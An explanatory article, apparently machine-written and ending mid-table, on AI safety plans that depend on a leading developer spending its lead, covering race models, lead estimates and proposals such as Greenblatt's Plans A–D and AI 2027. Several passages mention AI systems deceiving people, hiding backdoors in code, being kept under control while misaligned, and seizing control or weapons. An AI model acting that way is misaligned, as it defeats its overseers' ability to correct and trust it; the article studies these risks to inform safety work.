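# AI safety plans that depend on the leading developer having time to spare

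## What it means for an AI developer to have time to spare

Several well-known plans for building advanced artificial intelligence safely depend on the leading company being able to slow down, do the safety work its next system needs, and still be in the lead afterwards. Most of these plans come from AI companies that compete with one another for customers, staff and computing power.

The companies in question are the frontier developers, whose best AI models are among the most capable in existence. Three American firms stand out in late 2026: OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their competitors are Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek in China. The competition is close in both model quality and release timing. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's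 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, describes the stages a model usually goes through before and after release. Developers first collect and clean a huge number of examples, largely from the internet. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from these data, for instance by predicting the next piece of a text, which takes very large amounts of computing power. Further training (fine-tuning) then shapes the model for particular uses, often using data that people have labeled by hand. After release, the developer monitors and updates the model. The stages overlap in practice, and a developer may go back and forth between them.

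After a model is trained and before it is released, only the company's own staff use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this period internal deployment. It matters more than it once did because developers now use their models to write code and do AI research, so a model used internally can speed up the development of its successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility that a company never releases a model and only uses it internally.

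A delay can come at any of these points, and Anthropic gave three examples in 2026. It put off pretraining its next Claude model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Earlier that year, it had held back a model called Claude Mythos for four months, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended that decision in October.

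These delays differ in how much work they hold up. Postponing pretraining postpones every later step. During the 14-day wait the model already exists, and staff may use it for security and alignment work (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend), but not to make future models more capable. A hold on release lets research inside the company continue as before, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer holds before release as slowing AI development.

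### Lead, margin and spending a lead

A developer's *lead* is the time the next developer needs to reach the first one's current capability. It is measured in months, rather than in test scores or money, because the plans concern how long a company can wait.

A developer *spends* its lead when it delays training, internal use or release for the sake of safety and loses some or all of that lead as a result. Suppose a developer is five months ahead and its rivals continue at the same speed. If it delays for three months, it will have a two-month lead left. If it delays for six, it will be a month behind.

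The lead that remains after a delay depends heavily on how fast rivals work during it. If L is the original lead, D is the length of the delay, and s is the rivals' speed during the delay as a multiple of their usual speed, the remaining lead is L − sD. With a lead of five months and a delay of three, one month remains if rivals work a third faster than usual, and three months remain if they work a third slower. Rivals might speed up because they see a chance to win, or slow down because they had been learning from the leader's models and now have fewer new ones to learn from.

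A developer's *margin* is the part of its lead that it could give up and still be ahead. In principle this is nearly the whole lead, but a developer seldom knows its lead exactly, so the margin it can count on is smaller. If the evidence is consistent with any lead between three and seven months, the developer can safely give up a little under three, even though its best guess is five.

Estimates of a lead usually measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) scored about as well on cybersecurity in October 2026 as the top closed models had six to seven months before. That figure equals the lead as defined above only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leaders did. A follower with less computing power may be slower,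 and one that can copy from the leaders' published work may be faster.

*Near-parity* is a state in which the top developers are so close that a delay of weeks can change who is first. The autumn of 2026 came near to this, at least for models on sale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In late October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November. The same model had just displaced one of Google's from first place on a different scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Amodei wrote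 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

### Four things people call a lead

People who say that a company is ahead may be referring to its best released model, its best internal model, its computing power or its revenue.

Released models are the easiest to compare, since outsiders can run the same tests on all of them. Rankings such as Epoch AI's and most public statements about which developer is ahead are based on released models.

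Most of the safety plans depend on the developer's best internal model, because the most capable systems exist inside a company before anywhere else. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into how developers use AI in-house. Stix and colleagues expect the gap between internal and released models to grow. They argue that a developer that automates its own research gets further ahead by using its best model, and then has a reason to sell less of what it has.

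A lead in computing power lets a developer train a larger next model or run more experiments. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Such a ratio does not translate directly into months, because each step in capability takes several times the computing power of the one before. ChinaTalk makes this point in arguing that a company could give up a large share of its chips and lose less ground than expected. If each step took three times as much computing power as the last, a developer with three times its rival's computing power would be only one step ahead.

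Revenue pays for the chips and the staff. A company that doesn't sell its best model can lose sales to a competitor without losing any capability.

The Mythos case shows that a developer's lead in the models it has built can differ from its lead in the models it has released. By Amodei's account, quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. During that time, rankings of released models could include only Anthropic's older, weaker ones. The company could be months ahead on what it had built but level or behind on what customers could buy, and it was also forgoing sales. Rivals looking at the public rankings would have underestimated how far behind they were. However, the size of the lead is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody outside the company could measure it.

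The same confusion arises in comparisons between countries. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American debate about China mixes the gap in model capability with other supposed advantages, many of which have little bearing on progress at the frontier. She thinks this is why China always seems to be catching up, even while evaluations keep showing its models behind.

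### The argument the plans share

Behind the various plans lies one argument, which has six premises:

1. Some developer is ahead, and knows that it is.
2. Its lead is longer than the safety work takes.
3. It is willing to spend that lead.
4. Its rivals do not overtake it in the meantime.
5. The time it buys reduces the risk.
6. When the time runs out, the world is in an acceptable state.

A plan that needs all six conditions is more fragile than any one of them suggests. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, all six would be true only about 26% of the time. That figure isn't a forecast, because the conditions are not independent. For example, a developer with a long lead will be more willing to spend some of it.

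Knowing who is ahead is getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment published in November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR was testing public models. A developer can't test a rival's unreleased models or see its timetable. For example, techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run that it postponed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on what competitors are doing, and warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions apply.

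No one has settled how large a lead would be enough, either. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. She got no clear answer, and inferred from the policies on offer that the real one was "the larger, the better". The time needed is just as uncertain, because developers cannot know in advance when they will find a fault in a model or how long the fix will take. Anthropic, for example, announced "at least" six weeks, with no upper limit.

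Willingness to delay depends partly on who bears the losses. The developer bears them at once, while the benefits go to everyone, including its competitors. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to techtrenches.dev. Amodei (2026) maintains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His account is some evidence of willingness, though he made those decisions himself.

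A lead that is long enough at the start may not last. Rivals can invest more money, make a discovery or steal the leader's model. In its policy, Anthropic fears that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Whether extra time reduces risk depends on when a developer uses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) objects that when people called for a pause in 2023, nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little to learn from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels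 of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. If he is right, a month of delay helps more when models are close to those levels, and a developer that uses up its lead too soon may waste it.

These plans also depend on the danger having eased by the time the lead runs out, a premise that gets less attention than it should. Even if the leader uses its months well and produces a safe model, another developer will have its own model a few months later, and the leader's care will have done nothing to make that one safe. Something else must have changed by then, such as rivals adopting the same safeguards or governments requiring them. Amodei also expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones, which would make the later models less dangerous.

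Three plans build on this argument, and they put the strain in different places.

The oldest such plan is a promise to help a rival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The plan depends most on developers being able to tell who is ahead, and on a company that is behind being willing to give up its own attempt so that the leader has one fewer competitor.

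Anthropic's strategy is to stay at the frontier and adopt safety practices that other developers then copy because they compete for the same staff and customers. Amodei calls this a race to the top. The strategy depends most on the state of the industry when the lead ends, since the practices must have spread by the time rivals catch up. It needs a lead less than the other plans do, because Amodei thinks a company that is not in first place can still influence others in this way to some extent.

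Under the third plan, a developer promises to halt training or release if a model reaches a predefined dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards are ready. The developer's lead must outlast the safety work so that rivals don't overtake it during the halt. Anthropic gave the behaviour of other developers as its reason for rewriting its own promise in February 2026.

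## Why a larger lead should allow more caution: the race model

Five years before OpenAI wrote its charter, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed mathematically the claim that a developer further ahead can be more careful. It modelled how much safety competing AI teams would choose if each wanted to finish first. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Economists who built models of AI races in 2026 still cite it.

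### Teams, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). In the previous section, s stood for rivals' speed. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk, because only the winner's AI is used.

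A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

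### How the lead sets the safety level

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s and the runner-up accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. That success is worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

The runner-up can also undercut the leader. To win, it must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then finish first, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Undercutting is the better choice if

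s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's expected payoff from winning is s, so it chooses the highest s that does not provoke the runner-up. This is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that at this level the runner-up's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

The model has no unit of time, but suppose complete safety requires 12 months of delay. A three-month lead is then 0.25 on the model's scale. With e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.5, so it spends six months on precautions and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win only by stopping at three months of precautions, which would give it a 25% chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it has a 50% chance of an outcome it values half as much as its own success, so it has no reason to cut its precautions to win. With e = 1, the leader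 chooses only s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

The same calculation gives the chance of disaster for other leads:

| Lead | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| 3 months | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leading developer can choose complete safety once its lead reaches e × 12 months, which is six months at e = 0.5 and a year at e = 1.

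In the example with e = 0.5, the leader spends six months on precautions with a lead of only three months. It still wins because the runner-up also fears a disaster and needs time for its own precautions. The leader's time for safety shrinks to the length of its lead only at e = 1, because the runner-up is then willing to take no precautions.

Halving enmity (e) therefore improves safety as much as doubling the lead (Δ). Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to lower enmity. A promise like OpenAI's to help a rival would also take the runner-up out of the race, so the leader would only have to worry about the next team down.

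### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how dangerous the race is on average, before anyone knows who will be ahead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means capability matters much more than skimping on safety. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 67% chance of disaster, and five such teams face an 83% chance.

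This race is bad for the teams themselves. The payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, makes a team's expected payoff proportional to expected safety. So the two teams facing a 67% chance of disaster can each expect only a third of the payoff they would get if both were completely safe.

Later work on the number of competitors mostly points the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. It also finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value. The 2013 model contains an exception. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner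 is unlikely to be weak. More competitors can then make the race safer if capability matters enough.

Less intuitively, the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, because both choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

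Knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, even though it can reassure a frightened team that nobody is close behind. A team that learns it is far ahead can at most raise its safety level to 1, while a team that learns it is level with a rival may cut its precautions to almost nothing. Uninformed teams have to choose one safety level for all possible gaps, so a close race tempts them less to cut precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call the result surprising and note that it weakens when enmity is low and capability matters little. Under those conditions, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

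This seems to conflict with the plans described in the previous section, which need a developer to know that it is ahead. The two points can both be true, because a leader that knows it has a long lead can use it to be more cautious, but the tests that would reveal a long lead would also reveal a tie if there were one.

The result also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let decisiveness vary and find that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except when the race is highly decisive. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the danger from those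 that discover they are close.

### What the simple race assumes

In the 2013 model, the race ends when the first AI is finished, so a less careful developer that finishes second cannot cause a disaster. The model therefore assumes that the danger has eased by the time the lead runs out, which the companies can only hope will happen under their plans.

In the model, precautions always slow a team down, and their only benefit is a lower chance of disaster. Taken literally, the formula implies that two tied teams would take no precautions. But Anthropic postponed a training run in the autumn of 2026, when the best models on sale were nearly tied. It may have had a larger lead in unreleased models, or it may have expected its caution to attract staff and customers.

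*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because rivals then use versions they would otherwise have left alone. In one example, a state that is behind uses its most powerful version if the chance of disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. If the chance is slightly higher, the state holds back, which lowers the overall risk of the race.

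The worked example above also assumes that every month of precautions removes the same amount of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which the value of a month's pause depends on when it happens. A one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.117, which would raise a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 28%. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. By then the existing AI model is dangerous to keep running, and new safety knowledge can reduce little of the risk that remains.

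This is the opposite of Amodei's view that a delay is worth most when models are close to dangerous levels. The views differ because Amodei assumes that stronger models make safety research more productive, while the benchmark in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* leaves this effect out. The paper acknowledges that the effect could reverse its result.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

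Later models also replace the single choice with a race over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Unsafe work is faster, but only those who choose it bear the risk. Stafford and colleagues question whether close races are always the most dangerous.

The model has two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology. A state that uses it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. In one example, the most powerful version carries an 11% risk of disaster and a version one step down carries a 1% risk. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

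Suppose one state is a level behind and very hostile to the other. Its best chance may be to use the most powerful version it has, at the full 11% risk. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version one step below its limit, at a 1% risk, so a tie would be safer than a gap. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens when enmity is high and the lagging state's technology has a good chance of deciding the race. If either is low, the lagging state waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. The risk is often lowest when the lagging state has almost no chance of winning even if it is reckless.

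So a lead that is long enough to make a rival desperate, but too short to make it give up, could be worse than no lead. This can't happen in the 2013 model, where a runner-up that can't profitably undercut the leader is harmless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, even a weak competitor has some chance of winning at each attempt, which is closer to how research works. But their paper is a preliminary draft, and it considers only the least risky equilibrium, so it describes rivals that coordinate unusually well. In both models, more enmity never makes the race safer.

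The size of the gap may also determine whether rivals can make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is within certain limits.

### Leaders that let their rivals catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a leader may slow down and give up its lead altogether, whereas the leader in the 2013 model slows down and still wins. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

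Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low. If the risk is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, and the leader can do better by slowing down. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen after its rival catches up. In one example, the leader slows to the pace of safety research while the follower continues at full speed. If both firms keep to the safe pace once the follower has caught up, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader. If the follower would keep racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down first and 0.3448 from racing immediately, so it races.

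The difference is only 1.5%, but it comes from the premise that gets the least attention in the plans in the previous section. At the level of risk in this example, a pause that provides safety only while it lasts isn't worth the lost lead. If the risk is high enough, even a brief slowdown is worthwhile, although the rival narrows the gap and keeps racing. The leader also races if safety research is too far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

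In this model, information about a rival's progress helps sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm build a large secret lead before its rival reacts. Information has no such effect in the single-move race, because nobody has time to respond to what they learn. A developer that holds back a finished model for safety lengthens the same delay, unless it lets outsiders see the model in the meantime.

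A leader's pause can also encourage the follower to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race. When the gap is wider, under some conditions the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause.

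That last condition also fits the 2013 formula. Suppose a team values winning at 1, a rival's win at 0 and a disaster at −C. On the 2013 scale, where a disaster counts as 0 and a win as 1, enmity (e) is then 1/(1 + C). A team that thinks a disaster is as bad as winning is good has e = 0.5. If it comes to think a disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, e falls to 0.25, and a three-month lead is then enough for complete safety in the worked example. The runner-up's fear of disaster therefore gives the leader more time.

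*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much one developer can achieve by slowing down alone. In the paper's model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one limit binds all three, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If only one company keeps to that limit, its rivals slow down only partway, and some of the benefit is lost.

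These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. That choice largely determines how much of the hurry in the model comes from competition.

A follower also needs time to take advantage of a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause. After both sides have paused for two years, it would need less than six months, so the lead gives less protection the longer the pause lasts. Competition itself can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay releasing its AI to learn from its rivals' experience.

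### How people behave in such a race

All these results assume that the competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple race instead. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

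The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. A player's general attitude to risk made no clear difference either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Position in the race also seemed to matter. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

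This result fits the idea that a lead allows caution, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at race position only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking.

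## How much time the plans assumed, and what it was for

The race model works for a lead of any length, but anyone planning for a real race has to say how much time the leader will have. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) says this depends on how much governments and companies will give up to keep AI from pursuing aims its developers did not intend. If governments cooperate closely across borders, he allows ten years for safety work and slow, controlled progress (Plan A). If only the US government acts, it secures one to three years (Plan B). If the leading AI company has to rely on itself, it can use its lead of two to nine months (Plan C). In Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from management.

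Only Plan C depends on a lead that one company already has. That lead is at most nine months, which is less than the minimum time Greenblatt expects a government to provide.

### Months for a company, years for a government

Other plans for a single company use similar figures. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland say is largely guesswork, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind.

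*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed proposal for Plan C, which its authors call a very rough draft. They assume that rivals would overtake the leader within one to 12 months, and that the leader's management is willing to slow down for several months. They think that AI systems seizing control is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the plan.

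In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, calls a two-year American lead over China healthy and says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He expects that developers may have to stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment. If China continued at the same speed during that time, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, and developers with a two-month lead would end up four months behind.

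Aschenbrenner offers these numbers as illustrations and does not derive the six months from any particular piece of work. He also thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. He adds that a few months might be enough if the race is fast enough. A government that expects a lead of a few months to decide a war has a strong reason to keep every month, which makes the lead harder to use for safety work.

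A government can also create a lead by removing competitors. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a passage from the ending of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain slows down. In that passage, the US president effectively shuts down the artificial general intelligence projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then only has to worry about China.

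The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, later proposed a plan that needs no leader. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* holds that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a principle directly opposed to Plan C: companies in several countries should reach similar levels of capability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead.

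How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the length of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, made this point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. A three-month lead could be overwhelming in the first case and trivial in the second.

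Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) uses milestones instead of dates. Clymer advises an imaginary developer, Magma, to build stronger models quickly until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research. Until then, most of Magma's safety effort goes into preparation. Extra time becomes more useful once Magma has AI systems that can do safety research, so using up its lead before then would accomplish less.

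| Plan | Date | Whose lead | Assumed length | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | The leading project | Important only relative to the length of the takeoff | No set use; he asks whether the leader could gain decisive power |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | The United States and its allies, over China | Two years is healthy; two months leaves no margin | A delay of perhaps six months for safety, then a deal with China |
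| Clymer | 2025 | An imaginary responsible developer | Milestones instead of months | Safety research by AI, or time to arrange a joint pause |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 2025 | OpenBrain, over other companies | Three to nine months at the outset | In the slowdown ending, building AI that people can check |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | 2025 | None; governments cooperate | Ten years | Extensive safety work and slow progress |
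| Greenblatt, Plan B | 2025 | The United States | One to three years | Focused safety work |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2025 | The leading company | Two to nine months | Safety work, then a quick handover to AI |
| Greenblatt, Plan D | 2025 | None that the company will spend | No figure | A small team's work on reducing risk |
| Alignment roadmap | 2026 | A responsible leading company | One to 12 months | A pause before handing over to AI |
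| AI Futures Project | 2026 | None; governments agree | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 | Preparing the world for superintelligence |

These lengths measure different things. The figure in *AI 2027* is the gap at the start of the story, while the roadmap's figure is the time until a rival overtakes the leader. The ten-year figures are delays that everyone shares, so they don't require anyone to be ahead.

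None of these assumptions is a measurement of the gap between real developers, and events have already put one of them in doubt. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks Aschenbrenner down for expecting that companies' private methods would protect their lead. It argues that private methods can't do this if others can cheaply copy the best models' abilities, though it allows that his claim might still be true at the very frontier.

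### What the months were to buy

Developers need the time because their main method of correcting models only works when people can judge the results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate what a model does, and training makes the behaviour they rated highly more common. Aschenbrenner's chapter *Superalignment* gives an example of where this fails. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, human raters cannot tell whether the code contains a hidden way in for attackers.

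Aschenbrenner is optimistic that researchers can find a replacement by trial and error. They might use AI assistants to point out suspicious lines of code to human reviewers, or study whether a model trained to be honest on easy tasks stays honest on hard ones. They might also learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to detect deception. All this takes repeated experiments, and he thinks AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in under a year. A six-month delay during that period would give researchers time to check whether a method still works before they rely on it for a stronger model.

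Repairing a model with bad aims takes more work than testing one. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* begins with a model called Safer-1, which OpenBrain treats as misaligned and keeps under control. Safer-1 thinks in English that people can follow, so it can do research under supervision before anyone trusts it. AI systems do most of the intellectual work and all of the programming. People read the experiment reports, examine the arguments that each system is safe, and debate what to do next. Without AI, the same work would take hundreds of top researchers many years.

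Security protects the lead. If China steals an American model's weights (its trained parameters), it gets the model without having to train it, and a two-year lead could disappear in a day. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American companies would leak key discoveries in the next 12 to 24 months unless they secured their work. He expected that China could use stolen methods, since a researcher could explain the essentials in an hour-long phone call.

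Poor security also affects when a company should slow down. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American work, an American slowdown slows China too and shrinks the lead only a little. In that case, the alignment roadmap suggests that American companies might go only as fast as China would by itself.

The developer would use some of its spare time to gain more. The roadmap proposes using AI systems to develop ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement, and to produce demonstrations of danger that might persuade governments to act. If this worked, a company that began with a few months under Plan C could end up with the years available under Plan A or B. The roadmap also suggests weapons research to extend a country's lead, but acknowledges that this would be dangerous, especially if the AI systems took control of the weapons.

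### Stretching a short lead with AI labour

A few months is very little time for human researchers to solve a problem they have worked on for years, so plans that rely on such a short lead expect AI to do most of the research. If AI systems let a safety team work ten times as fast, a one-month delay gives it ten months' worth of research. A nine-month lead, the longest Greenblatt assumes a company would have, gives it seven and a half years' worth.

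AI companies expect to hand safety work to AI whether or not they have a lead. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that they have in effect admitted they will have to do so once AI can improve itself. Greenblatt told Transformer that they fear humanity will otherwise be "left in the dust".

How much AI speeds up safety research affects when to pause. Suppose a company has a four-month lead and can use it to pause either earlier, when its AI systems triple the speed of safety research, or later, when they multiply it by ten. The earlier pause would give it a year's worth of research, and the later one 40 months' worth. Waiting also lets the company study models more like the ones it is worried about.

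The roadmap's preparation phase lasts until AI triples the research labour available for building new models. The company then keeps improving its models while it strengthens safeguards and learns to use the models for safety work. It pauses when the models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research but can't yet be trusted to do so. During the pause, it tries to make them trustworthy without making them generally more capable.

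The drawback of this schedule is that the company must operate increasingly dangerous models before it pauses. Until then it relies on control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it. The schedule also assumes that the risk before the pause is fairly low compared with the risk after it, which the summary of the roadmap states but the draft does not. The draft recognises a case for pausing earlier if control might fail earlier. Even so, it says that accepting some extra danger at first would probably lower the total risk by leaving more time for the later work.

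A company also has to take its rivals' AI into account. Suppose a rival is six months behind at its present speed, but AI triples the pace of its work, so it catches up in two months. If the leader's safety team works ten times as fast during those two months, it gets 20 months' worth of research done. If the rival also works ten times as fast, it catches up in about 18 days, and the leader gets only six months' worth done. AI labour therefore increases the safety research a leader can do during its lead only if it speeds up that research more than it speeds up the rival's work on capability.

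A lead of L months at the rival's usual speed lasts L/s months if the rival speeds up by a factor of s. If the leader's safety research speeds up by a factor of k, it completes kL/s months' worth of ordinary work in that time. A leader with better models than its rival should get a somewhat larger speedup, but theft of those models could remove that advantage. The roadmap's range of one to 12 months is already the time until a rival overtakes, so it does not need to be divided by s.

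### Work that AI does not speed up

The tenfold figure assumes that every part of safety research goes ten times as fast. But a three-week training run takes three weeks however quickly an AI wrote the code for it. More AI researchers can run more experiments at once only if there are enough chips, and they can't start an experiment that depends on an earlier result until they have that result.

If a share p of the work speeds up by a factor of k and the rest stays at its old speed, one month gives

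1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

months' worth of ordinary work, provided that the steps follow one another. The slow part soon sets the limit:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | One month's worth at 10 times the speed | One month's worth at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
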